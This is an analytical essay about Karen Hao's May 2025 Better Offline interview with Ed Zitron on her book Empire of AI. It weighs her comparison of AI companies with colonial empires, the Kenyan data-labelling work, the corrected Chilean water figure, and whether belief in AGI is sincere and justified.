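# Karen Hao's interview with Ed Zitron about "Empire of AI" on the podcast Better Offline (May 2025)

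## The episode, the two speakers and the book

Better Offline's *Empires of AI With Karen Hao* (2025) is a podcast interview about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the people who run it and its rivals. The host, Ed Zitron, released it on 14 May 2025, six days before Penguin Press published Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, the book they discuss. It is a single 52-minute episode. Better Offline is a weekly show about the technology industry. Podnews' *Better Offline* lists its publishers as Cool Zone Media and iHeartPodcasts.

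Hao and Zitron seem to have recorded the episode only a day or two before release. Near the end, Zitron mentions a Bloomberg headline that has come out "just as we're recording this", about American tariffs making it hard for the Japanese investment group SoftBank to raise money for Stargate, its $500 billion plan to build AI data centres with OpenAI. PYMNTS's *SoftBank's Stargate AI Investment Could Be Grounded by Tariff Worries* dates the Bloomberg story to Monday 12 May. But by September, SoftBank (2025) and its partners were announcing five more sites and over $400 billion of investment within three years.

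### The two speakers

Hao earned a degree in mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked briefly at a technology start-up before turning to journalism. She joined *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 and became its senior editor for AI. From 2022 to 2023 she covered American and Chinese technology companies for the *Wall Street Journal*, and she has since written for *The Atlantic*. In PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*, she says she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI, for which she spent three days inside the company in August 2019. She also helped to create a Pulitzer Center programme that, according to the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, has trained thousands of journalists to cover AI.

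Zitron is an Englishman who went to college in Pennsylvania and settled in Las Vegas, where he started a public relations company. In 2020 he began a newsletter called Where's Your Ed At (KNPR, 2025). He still had both jobs when he wrote *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an article about OpenAI's board crisis for *Scientific American*. Its author's note describes his firm, EZPR, as a "national tech and business public-relations agency". One of the industry's loudest critics therefore also runs a technology publicity business, which presumably helps him recognise marketing claims.

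The podcast came later. Better Offline had only just started when the critic Paris Marx interviewed Zitron in March 2024, in a conversation published by The Nation (2024). By early 2026 his newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a *Guardian* interview reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks Zitron's forecasts and calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has come across. Two months after the episode, Zitron told KNPR that the abilities of AI systems had stayed the same for about two years.

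Hao had reported on AI since 2018, while Zitron says in the episode that he only began to look at it closely in 2023. Multitude's *Ed Zitron is Pissed Off About Big Tech* announces Zitron's book *Why Everything Stopped Working* for late 2026 from Penguin Random House, the parent of Hao's publisher, Penguin Press.

### OpenAI and three terms

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with the stated mission of developing AI that "benefits all of humanity". Altman, who had run the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, became chief executive in 2019. That year OpenAI also set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, which could raise money from investors and pay them returns up to a fixed limit. Microsoft made an initial investment of $1 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing for years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November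 2022, and within weeks Google's management issued an internal "code red" about the threat to its search business, according to Deck's *The True Threat of OpenAI* (2025). A year later the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. By October 2025, a share deal had valued the company at $500 billion, according to Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025).

ChatGPT runs on a *large language model*, an AI system that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions. Larger models have billions of parameters. A model that predicts text well enough can also answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code.

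*Scaling* means making such models better by making everything about them bigger. Deck describes the "scaling laws" that OpenAI popularised as a predictable relation between a model's performance and three quantities: the training data, the computation spent on training and the number of parameters. He adds that increasing the three improves performance proportionally, which is too generous. Kaplan and colleagues, who published the best-known version of the laws at OpenAI in 2020, found power laws with very small exponents. If $L$ is the model's prediction error and $C$ the computation, used as efficiently as possible, then roughly

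$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Each tenfold increase in computation reliably reduces the error by about 11 per cent. A company whose strategy depends on this relation will need chips, electricity and data on a scale that few others can afford, and Hao traces much of the industry's demand for resources to this relation.

The idea also explains a joke that puzzles Zitron in the episode. He half remembers a line from the book about OpenAI's secrets fitting on a grain of rice, and wonders whether anyone there has any intellectual property. According to Deck, the secret was the single word "scale". Employees were boasting of how simple their method was. Zitron's question still has some force, since a secret that short is not hard to copy.

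*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is what OpenAI says it is trying to build. PBS gives the common definition, a theoretical AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition Hao quotes in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at tasks nobody pays for. Hao complains that people at OpenAI never agreed on what they meant by the term.

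### How Hao made the book

*Empire of AI* rests on about 300 interviews. Hao spoke to more than 250 people, according to *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'* (Cadwalladr, 2026), including more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, according to Deck. She also had company memos and Slack messages. For the chapters set outside Silicon Valley, she reported from several other countries, including Kenya, where she met a man who had filtered violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and Chile and Uruguay, where she met people fighting proposed data centres.

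OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. It had refused to speak to Hao for three years after her first profile. For the book, its communications team invited her to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Altman did not give her an interview either, as Inskeep (2025) noted when he spoke to her on the radio on publication day. OpenAI did not reply to his network's request for comment. Before the book came out, Altman wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the forthcoming books about them, and complained of people intent on twisting things. He named the two authors, Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, but not Hao, who thought the post was aimed at her.

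Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, appeared on the same day as Hao's and is a useful check on it. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* treats Hagey's book as more or less the authorised version, written with access to Altman, his family and his friends, and finds Hao's account sharper because she had no such access. The two books still largely agree on the facts, and Transformer's *Book Review* finds that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book and often adds to it. However, the two authors drew on many of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were separate.

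Hao tells Zitron that she froze the manuscript in the first days of January 2025, "right before Deep Seek, right before Stargate". On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* explains that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shook the American industry later that month with a model that was comparable to the leading American ones and far cheaper to make. SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle had announced Stargate a few days earlier, on 21 January, the date of Gerut's (2025) report, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*. Hao mentions the two only to explain why the book has so little about recent products, but both bear on her argument. Stargate is the most extreme example of the pursuit of scale, while DeepSeek was a sign that a competitive model might need much less of it.

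*Empire of AI* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* put it among the best books of 2025. *Time* named Hao one of the hundred most influential people in AI that year. In December 2025, she corrected the book's comparison of a Chilean data centre's water use with the local community's, which was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. In 2026, after this correction, she won the National Book Critics Circle Award for nonfiction, a Whiting Award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein prize for journalism. The Whiting Foundation praised her for exposing the "hubris and moral bankruptcy" of the people behind AI, endorsing her thesis as well as her prose. Hao's page for the book also lists the *Los Angeles Times* and Porchlight book awards.

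In one of the admiring reviews, Deck finds the comparison with colonial empires compelling. His one reservation, which also applies to the podcast, is that the comparison often fades into the background while Hao returns to intrigue at OpenAI's offices.

### The running order

The comparison breaks down much sooner on the podcast. The conversation covers the following subjects in order, and their shares are rough estimates based on transcript length.

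| Subject | Share |
|---|---|
| AI companies as empires: data, land, energy, water, labour | 5% |
| Why the book has more on research than on products | 3% |
| Hao's 2019 visit, OpenAI's secrecy and early disorganisation | 12% |
| Belief in AGI as a kind of religion | 8% |
| What Altman believes, and why he persuades people | 10% |
| The board crisis and the employees' share sale | 9% |
| Jack Clark, how insiders and reporters come to believe, the lure of AGI | 24% |
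| Dario Amodei and his quarrel with Altman | 12% |
| The unhappiness of AI leaders, Stargate, Altman's public optimism | 8% |
| Fidji Simo's appointment and Altman as a manager | 6% |
| Sign-off and credits | 3% |

Clark and Amodei worked at OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic, its main rival, which Amodei runs. Simo was about to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications.

Labour, data and the environment take up only the opening minutes. Hao covers all three in one answer of under 400 words, in which she names no company, country or worker, and listeners would not learn that she had been to Kenya or Chile. Most of the hour is about what people in the industry believe and what they are like. Zitron returns to colonialism three times, each time to talk about the rulers. He compares AGI with the religion that the British exported, says the feud between Altman and Amodei reminds him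 of colonial Britain, and at the end describes Altman as a man who wants a ruler's power without the work of ruling.

Zitron's choice of questions accounts for much of this. He asks Hao to explain the empire comparison but never to defend it, then asks why OpenAI seemed to ship so few products. Hao doesn't bring the conversation back to the comparison. She says that research is her expertise and that she wanted the book to focus on it.

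The conversation is friendly, and Zitron ends it by calling Hao's "a really great book". Where they differ, Hao is usually more careful. For instance, Zitron suspects that researchers' fear of AI is a pose, but Hao tells him that the fear she encountered was sincere. She also acknowledges some of her own guesses. She says that she had done no reporting on Simo's appointment and that her account of how Amodei turned from scientist into businessman is partly conjecture. Her remarks on these two subjects deserve less weight than those based on her interviews.

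The published transcript also contains errors, so exact quotations should be checked against the audio. The episode page credits the transcript to the podcast's creator, but the errors look like those of speech-recognition software. It renders Hao as "Howe", Altman as "Moultman", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, as "Yadowski". These errors are easy to spot, but others change the meaning. Hao contrasts "boomers", who expect AI to bring utopia, with "doomers", who fear that it will end humanity, but the transcript has "boomers and boomers". A moment later, it turns "AI can kill us all" into "I can kill us all". It also labels the speakers only by number and sometimes puts half of one person's sentence under the other's.

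## Hao's case that AI companies resemble colonial empires

Zitron first asks why Hao describes the progress of AI companies as a kind of colonialism. She answers that European empires took resources that were not theirs, paid their workers little or nothing, and justified this with a civilising mission, the claim that they were bringing progress to everyone. She says AI companies do the same. They take data, land, energy and water. They exploit the workers who help make the models, and they harm labour again by selling technology that automates jobs. Their civilising mission is to build AGI for the benefit of humanity. Hao says colonialism is the only frame she has found that conveys the scale of what is happening.

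Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she began to notice the pattern in 2019, for instance when facial recognition companies went to South Africa to collect images of Black faces. At first she called the whole industry an empire. In the book she treats each company as its own empire, because empires justified themselves partly through rivalry, each claiming it had to be strong because the others were worse. OpenAI first cast Google as the evil empire, and later China.

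Hao's evidence for the civilising mission is largely that OpenAI has repeatedly reinterpreted it. *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, a mixed review by the technical writer Tom Johnson on I'd Rather Be Writing, quotes her list. In 2015 the mission meant publishing research without needing to make money. By 2019 it meant raising a great deal of money, and in 2024 it meant giving people AI tools free or at a good price. Hao concludes that such a vague mission lets whoever runs the company direct its talent and capital however they like. That can be true even if everyone involved believes in the mission.

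### Data and copyright

On the podcast, Hao says only that the companies are laying claim to data that is not their own. According to Deck's summary, the book also describes how OpenAI chose to scrape as much of the internet as it could and deal with the copyright lawsuits later.

A company has to copy a book to train a model on it. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that a model learns patterns from books and does not republish them. Authors reply that the companies copied whole books, without paying, to build a product that can compete with them.

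In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal because of the harm to authors' markets. So "taking" fairly describes the pirated library, but American judges have not settled whether it describes the other uses.

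### Data work in Kenya

Hao's best-documented case of exploited labour is that of the Kenyan worker Mophat Okinyi. In 2021 OpenAI wanted a filter to stop its models from producing violent and sexual text. It hired Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data. An AI system would learn to recognise such text from many labelled examples.

Workers in Nairobi supplied the labels. They read each passage in full and sorted it by whether it was violent or sexual, how graphic it was, and whether it described abuse, including abuse of children. Some passages came from the worst parts of the internet, and OpenAI had its own models write others to get a wider range of examples. Okinyi's team handled sexual content, and his quota was 15,000 items a month, or nearly 700 every working day.

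*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for *TIME*, made the pay public. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) gives the range as $1.32 to $2 an hour and reports OpenAI's confirmation that Kenyans had worked on the filter. Okinyi's pay of less than $13 a day fits that range. His team leader, Mathenge, put his own pay at about $1 an hour in CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*. OpenAI said it had believed it was paying $12.50 an hour. Both sides could be right, since a contractor's rate also has to cover offices, managers and profit, but in that case most of OpenAI's money never reached the people who read the material.

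Okinyi developed insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and his wife left him. "It destroyed my mental health," he says in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. In 2023 former workers asked Kenyan lawmakers to investigate. Several said Sama had given them little psychological support, which Sama disputes, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Kiprono reports that OpenAI responded that Sama managed pay and counselling, and that workers could decline assignments without penalty. Mathenge saw a counsellor but thought him unqualified.

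Hao also recalls that when she first wrote about these workers for the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI told her that such work was necessary to achieve its mission of benefiting humanity. This is her closest example of a company using the civilising mission to excuse a specific harm, though it relies on her paraphrase of the reply.

It is unclear how typical Okinyi is. Fifty-one moderators worked on the OpenAI account in Nairobi, according to the *Guardian* report quoted in Jerz's *'It's destroyed me completely'*, and Johnson suspects that Hao picked the most heart-rending stories. *Too early to tell*, a critical review by Dessewffy, raises a sociological objection. It cites Hao's chapter on Venezuela, where data work kept people alive while the economy collapsed, and argues that the work gave them limited agency as well as making them vulnerable. On this view, AI companies profited from existing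 poverty but did not cause it. That seems right, but it is a weak defence of paying people under $2 an hour to read descriptions of child abuse.

### Jobs

Hao also counts automation as exploitation. She tells Zitron that AI is eroding people's labour rights "as we speak", and around the same time she told Goodman (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push for Artificial Intelligence*, that it was already having a huge impact on jobs. Part of her argument rests on OpenAI's definition of AGI, which uses economically valuable work as its test. In The Diplomat's *Why AI Companies Are Modern Day Empires* (2025), she says that a company with that goal intends to replace labour.

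The 2026 evidence is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they did not find the same for workers in general. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else explains at least part of the fall. Hao's claim of a "huge impact" was premature in May 2025 and is still too strong, except perhaps for young people in a few occupations.

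Even if job losses grow, they fit the colonial comparison badly. Colonial powers wanted more labour from the people they ruled and often forced them to supply it, whereas a company that automates a job wants less. Workers who are no longer needed have a serious complaint, but it doesn't particularly resemble the complaints of colonised people.

### Energy

The book describes planned AI campuses that would need 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts each, as much as a large city. Running continuously, a 1,000-megawatt campus would use nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year. All the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is somewhat under 2 per cent of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' consumption would double to 1,000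 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI's share of the increase would equal the annual consumption of about 44 campuses of 1,000 megawatts each.

Hao is right about the scale. The word "taking" is harder to justify, because data centres buy their electricity. She would need to show that their power use raises other people's bills or makes their air dirtier, and she doesn't try to on the podcast.

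### Water, and the thousandfold error

Nor does Hao give any figure for water on the podcast. The book does, and its most striking one was wrong.

In 2019 Google sought approval for a data centre in Cerrillos, a part of greater Santiago with about 88,000 residents. Chile was nine years into a drought. A group of local water activists, MOSACAT, combed through the 347-page filing and found that the data centre could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. Over a year that comes to

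$$169 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 5.33 \text{ billion litres}.$$

Hao compared this with a government document that listed the residents' use in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. The document's figures were actually in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. Dividing the data centre's figure by the residents' figure gave 1,045, so Hao wrote in the book that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population. She repeated the claim to Hendrix nine days after the Zitron episode.

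Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, found the error by calculating water use per person. The original figure implied that each resident used about 0.2 litres a day for everything, but an adult needs at least two litres just to drink. In the correct units, the figure is about 159 litres, close to the Chilean average of 180 that he cites. Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake with her Chilean collaborator, thanked Masley and published the full calculation. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

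Masley had a second objection, which Hao rejected. The 169 litres were the most that Google could draw, not what it expected to use. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same limit and used about a fifth of it. Hao replies that there is no agreed discount to apply, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48 per cent more water for three existing data centres. The choice matters a good deal, especially if one compares the data centre with the whole local water system, which serves about 650,000 people:

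| Assumption | Compared with Cerrillos residents | Share of the water system's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Book as first printed | 1,045 times | not given |
| Correct units, full permit | 1.05 times | 10% |
| Correct units, a fifth of the permit | 0.21 times | 2% |

Masley himself gives 3 per cent for the last cell, because he rounds the data centre's likely use up to a million gallons a day. He also bases his discount on a single site. Google's data centre with the highest water use, in Iowa, consumed 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, according to WIRED (2025). That is about 118 litres a second, or 70 per cent of the Cerrillos limit. A data centre in Cerrillos would probably have used less than the maximum, but how much less is unknown.

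The project never used any water. Google halted it in 2024 after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

Hao also corrected a global estimate. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cites, at the University of California, Riverside, gave that range for *withdrawal*, which is all the water taken from a source, including what goes back. Most of it is water that power stations take and later return. The researchers' estimate for *consumption*, the water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large, and Masley calculates that drinking water makes up only about 3 per cent of Hao's number. She now writes "use", which is accurate, but many readers will still think the water is gone.

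Hao's local claim still holds in a much smaller form. One company sought permission to take about as much drinking water from a public supply as a municipality's residents use, during a historic drought. The evidence does not support the impression that AI is draining the world's fresh water. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water is not a nationwide crisis for the United States in the near term, but that building these data centres in places already short of water will be "a big problem". Masley goes further, arguing in a podcast with Jon Bateman (Bateman and Masley, 2026) that data centres do not use especially large amounts of resources. He also praised Hao's corrections.

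### Control over knowledge

In later interviews, Hao also stresses control over the production of knowledge, a feature of empire that she leaves out of her answer to Zitron. She told David Palumbo-Liu on his podcast *Speaking Out of Place* that over the past decade AI companies have hired most of the top researchers away from universities. She asked listeners to imagine climate science if oil and gas companies paid most climate scientists.

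The water dispute offers some support for this. In 2022 a city in Oregon spent months in court trying to keep a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centre used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret. Google began to publish such figures only after the case. In Uruguay the researcher Daniel Pena had to sue the environment ministry to see the water terms of a proposed Google data centre, and won in 2023. Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, but he didn't explain what "average" meant or whether he had counted training. Critics are more likely to get numbers wrong when companies withhold accurate ones, although the incorrect number in Hao's book came from the Chilean government, and Google's was correct.

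### Does the comparison hold?

Some reviewers accept the comparison. Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* likens AI companies to a coloniser that ravages its colonies to feed its own expansion, and praises Hao's clarity and objectivity. Two critical reviewers, Johnson and Dessewffy, complain that Hao develops only one historical parallel, the British East India Company. Johnson also notes that AI companies control no territory by military force and must obey the laws of the countries they work in.

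That parallel is weaker than she makes it sound, because the East India Company needed an army as well as trade to become an empire, and OpenAI has no soldiers. She tells Hendrix that the company began by trading with India, turned economic leverage into political leverage, and ruled the subcontinent for a couple of hundred years before the British state took over. She leaves out the company's army, which won Bengal by war in the 1750s and 1760s and had about 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. The company also ruled for about one century, not two.

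On the podcast, Hao concedes that AI companies are "not as overtly violent" as the old empires, but says a modern empire will look different after 150 years of social and moral progress. However, 150 years before the episode was 1875, and Europeans carried out most of their conquest of Africa after that, including Britain's conquest of Kenya. Her reasoning has a more serious flaw. If the absence of conquest only proves that empires have modernised, it can never count against the comparison, and she could excuse any other missing feature the same way.

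Hao can more easily answer the objection that hundreds of millions of people choose to use ChatGPT and many find it useful. People in Britain also chose to buy sugar, and their enjoyment of it was not evidence about conditions on the plantations. The relevant question is whether the people who bear the burdens agreed to them. Hao also writes that she is not dismissing AI in its entirety, and she admires a Māori project that uses speech recognition to help preserve the language.

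Basing the comparison on consent would also make it a claim that evidence could refute. A company would resemble an empire to the extent that the people who bear the burdens of its growth cannot refuse them. Activists in Cerrillos fought Google for years, and a court ruled against the project. Authors made Anthropic pay $1.5 billion. Colonial subjects could rarely do anything similar. Okinyi and his colleagues had far less power than the activists or authors. They could quit or, by OpenAI's account, decline an assignment, and they could petition afterwards. By this standard, the comparison fits the Kenyan case best and fits worst where the people affected have access to working courts.

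Dessewffy wonders whether Hao is just describing digital capitalism in more dramatic language. Deck, who likes the book, unintentionally gives this view some support when he writes that OpenAI is hardly the first Silicon Valley company to resemble a colonial power. If Facebook and Amazon also qualify, calling AI companies empires explains little about AI in particular. The term still draws attention to people whom most accounts of OpenAI leave out, which may be reason enough for a journalist to use it. But Hao told Palumbo-Liu that these companies "operate exactly like empires of old", and her evidence does not show so close a match.

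Hao returns to the idea in her last substantial remark on the podcast. When Zitron says that she describes an empire and also something petty underneath it, she calls this the "paradox of empire", in which an empire feels inevitable because it looks so strong, yet looks weak when examined closely. This is reasonable as history, since many empires looked permanent until shortly before they fell. But the argument has the same flaw as her remark about moral progress, because it counts both strength and weakness as signs of empire. Its main use is political, since people have a reason to resist the industry's dominance if it is not inevitable. Hao was still making that case in August 2026, when she spoke to Mahale in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability*.

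## Whether belief in AGI is sincere and whether it is justified

The AI industry seems inevitable in large part because of its talk of AGI, and Zitron suspects that many of the people talking don't mean it. He says that a lot of the people on LessWrong, an online forum known for discussing AI risk, are "full of shit". His theory is that they had nothing to believe in and agreed to believe in AGI. Hao also suspected at first that the talk of utopia and extinction was rhetoric, used to gain power. Then she interviewed people whose voices shook as they described their fear that the world might end, which she says surprised her more than anything else in her reporting.

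Zitron admits that he is surprised too, and then changes his objection. Perhaps they do believe it, he says, but there doesn't seem to be any real evidence for it. Hao never really answers this, because she explains at length how people come to believe in AGI but says little about whether they are right.

Hao's evidence of sincerity is fairly good. She spoke to some of the same people in 2019 and again for the book, and a few who had told her they didn't believe in AGI had become convinced. That is stronger evidence than a shaking voice, which is easy to misread. But she gives no names or numbers, and by then many OpenAI employees owned shares whose value depended on AGI seeming plausible. People who were willing to give up money for their beliefs are better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly, refused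 to sign a promise not to criticise the company. The *New York Times* reported in June 2024 that he expected to lose shares worth most of what he owned as a result. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares.

### Hao's visit to OpenAI

Hao began to doubt OpenAI in August 2019. The company had won a lot of goodwill by promising to share its research with the world, but she found it very secretive. Staff kept her on the first of three floors and limited her to approved interviews, in which researchers kept glancing at the communications officer in case they had said something proprietary. Jack Clark, a former journalist who had moved from OpenAI's communications to its policy work, refused when she asked him to walk her around the second floor.

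Hao's first interview was with Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. She asked why anyone should spend so much on AGI rather than on something else, and what they would want it to do. She also asked what a bad AGI would be like, since OpenAI's founding story was that it would build a good one before someone else built a bad one. She tells Zitron that they couldn't answer any of these questions.

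Her written account is more favorable to them. *Inside the story that enraged OpenAI*, an extract from the book that *MIT Technology Review* published five days after the episode, quotes Brockman as saying that AGI could help solve problems that humans can't, with climate change and medicine as examples. Hao then asks why that would take AGI and not just AI. The two men had an answer, though not one that would justify spending billions. Hao concluded that OpenAI was an ordinary Silicon Valley company after all, which raised money before working out what it was for.

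This is some evidence of how OpenAI was run in 2019, but little evidence about AGI, because people often build things before they know what to do with them. Physicists joked, for example, that the first laser was a solution looking for a problem.

### How the belief spreads

Hao compares OpenAI to Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which a religious order plants prophecies among the people of a desert planet so that its members can exploit them later. Many people who don't know the myth's origin come to believe it and, in Hao's telling, so do its inventors. She doesn't say who invented the AI myth, only that someone may once have known it was a trick. Another of her remarks implies that no trick was needed. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a workshop in 1956, wanted it to attract funders, but also to describe his actual goal of recreating human intelligence.

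Hao is more convincing on why the belief persists. People in AI talk mostly to others who believe in AGI, so nobody challenges them, and they watch their models do things that outsiders had called impossible. Boomers and doomers both treat this progress as confirmation. She is right that the progress can't settle the argument between them, because both groups expected it. But it counts against people who expected progress to stall, and she overlooks this when she compares the AI world to a polarised society where nobody meets information that could change their mind.

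Hao also says that those most convinced AGI is possible think human intelligence, or everything in the world, is computable, meaning that a machine following step-by-step rules could reproduce it. They conclude that they only need more data and more chips, but that doesn't follow. Perfect chess is computable, since a program could in principle examine every possible game, but no computer could ever get through them all. Intelligence might likewise be computable and still be out of reach of today's methods.

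Many scientists accept the premise that the brain obeys physical laws that a computer could in principle simulate. The best-known dissenter is the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that mathematical understanding isn't computable. But AGI as OpenAI defines it doesn't depend on this premise, because a system could outperform people at most paid work without reproducing how they think.

### Reporters and their sources

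Hao includes herself among the people at risk. When she began to cover AI, she found the idea of recreating human intelligence "intoxicating". She now deliberately steps away from technology companies after spending time with them. For the book, she interviewed OpenAI people in batches for a couple of weeks a month and tried to see things as they did, then talked only to other people until her vocabulary and priorities had returned to normal. She has also mostly avoided living in San Francisco, so she misses tips that other reporters pick up at parties.

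Zitron asks whether this kind of absorption explains Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist and co-host of the podcast Hard Fork. He found one of Roose's interviews "bizarre", but gives no example of a mistake by Roose. Hao answers by talking about her own habits and doesn't criticise Roose. Closeness to people in the industry also helps journalists get stories, and Roose wrote the *Times* report on Kokotajlo. By November 2026 Zitron had gone further, arguing in *Premium* that AI companies could not have raised the money for their recent models without flattering coverage, some of it from journalists who want to be friends with executives (Zitron, 2026).

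Critics who keep their distance also risk not noticing when the technology changes. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026) doubts that Zitron regularly tests the AI agents he writes about. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) answers critics who say he has never used a language model. He says he tries them from time to time, and describes spending half an hour with one to fix his son's Minecraft add-on. He now grants that they can speed up "small units of work" and do more than they used to, but says he would never trust one with anything important.

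### What Amodei believes

Hao says Dario Amodei truly believes in AGI and sincerely fears that it could end the world. But when Zitron mentions Amodei's forecast of AGI by 2027 or sooner, she says Amodei is wearing his "CEO hat" there. She thinks he tries to match Altman's stories because the two compete for the same capital.

Amodei made his own case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do from a computer, and its owner could run millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He bases his expectation that it will come soon mostly on extrapolation. Models have improved steadily with scale for about a decade. A few years ago they could barely write a line of code, and now they write much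 of Anthropic's, which speeds up work on the next models. He argues that if the trend continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years, though he says this isn't certain.

Hao may be right in her guess that Amodei believes the brain is a kind of computer, but it matters little because none of this depends on that premise. The weak point is the extrapolation, because plenty of trends have lasted a decade and then stopped. Amodei has also noticed the comparison with religion, and the essay warns against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

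In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The Glittering Eye's *Why Was He Wrong?* quotes a Futurism article that checked six months later and found that this had not happened. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the code contributed at Anthropic in September 2026. The forecast was therefore a year early even for Amodei's own company, but dismissing it as pure sales talk would have been less accurate.

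An AI executive can sincerely believe in AGI and also use that belief to sell his company. If he thinks that powerful AI is coming whatever he does, and that it would be catastrophic in careless hands, he has a reason to lead the race, and leading takes money. Investors respond to early dates, so he may give them the earliest dates he honestly thinks possible, and eventually stop noticing that he does it. Hao's description of Amodei is therefore more plausible than the idea that people like him must be pretending. But if she is right, his dates are harder to use, because a listener can't tell how far they reflect his scientific judgment rather than his need to raise money.

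### Does the origin of a belief count against it?

Even if Hao is right about closed circles and self-reinforcing beliefs, AGI could still be coming. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim just because of where it came from. In *Dune*, the planted prophecy more or less comes true, since the hero does see the future and overthrow the emperor.

Where the belief comes from still affects how much weight to give the believers' testimony. If people at AI companies would believe in AGI whatever happened, outsiders can learn nothing from their number or confidence and have to look at the evidence themselves. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer points out that people in every era have thought they were living at the great break in history, and that each group thought itself cleverer than the ones before. That is a good reason to start out sceptical, but outsiders should still consider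 what the systems can do.

The same kind of explanation also applies to sceptics. Zitron has an audience that likes hearing that AI is a con, much as Amodei has investors who like hearing the opposite. By August 2026, Zitron had nearly 115,000 newsletter subscribers, and the newsletter and podcast had become his business. He concedes on the podcast that his late start on AI may have influenced his views.

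### What AI can do in late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, about twice the score of the other models it lists.

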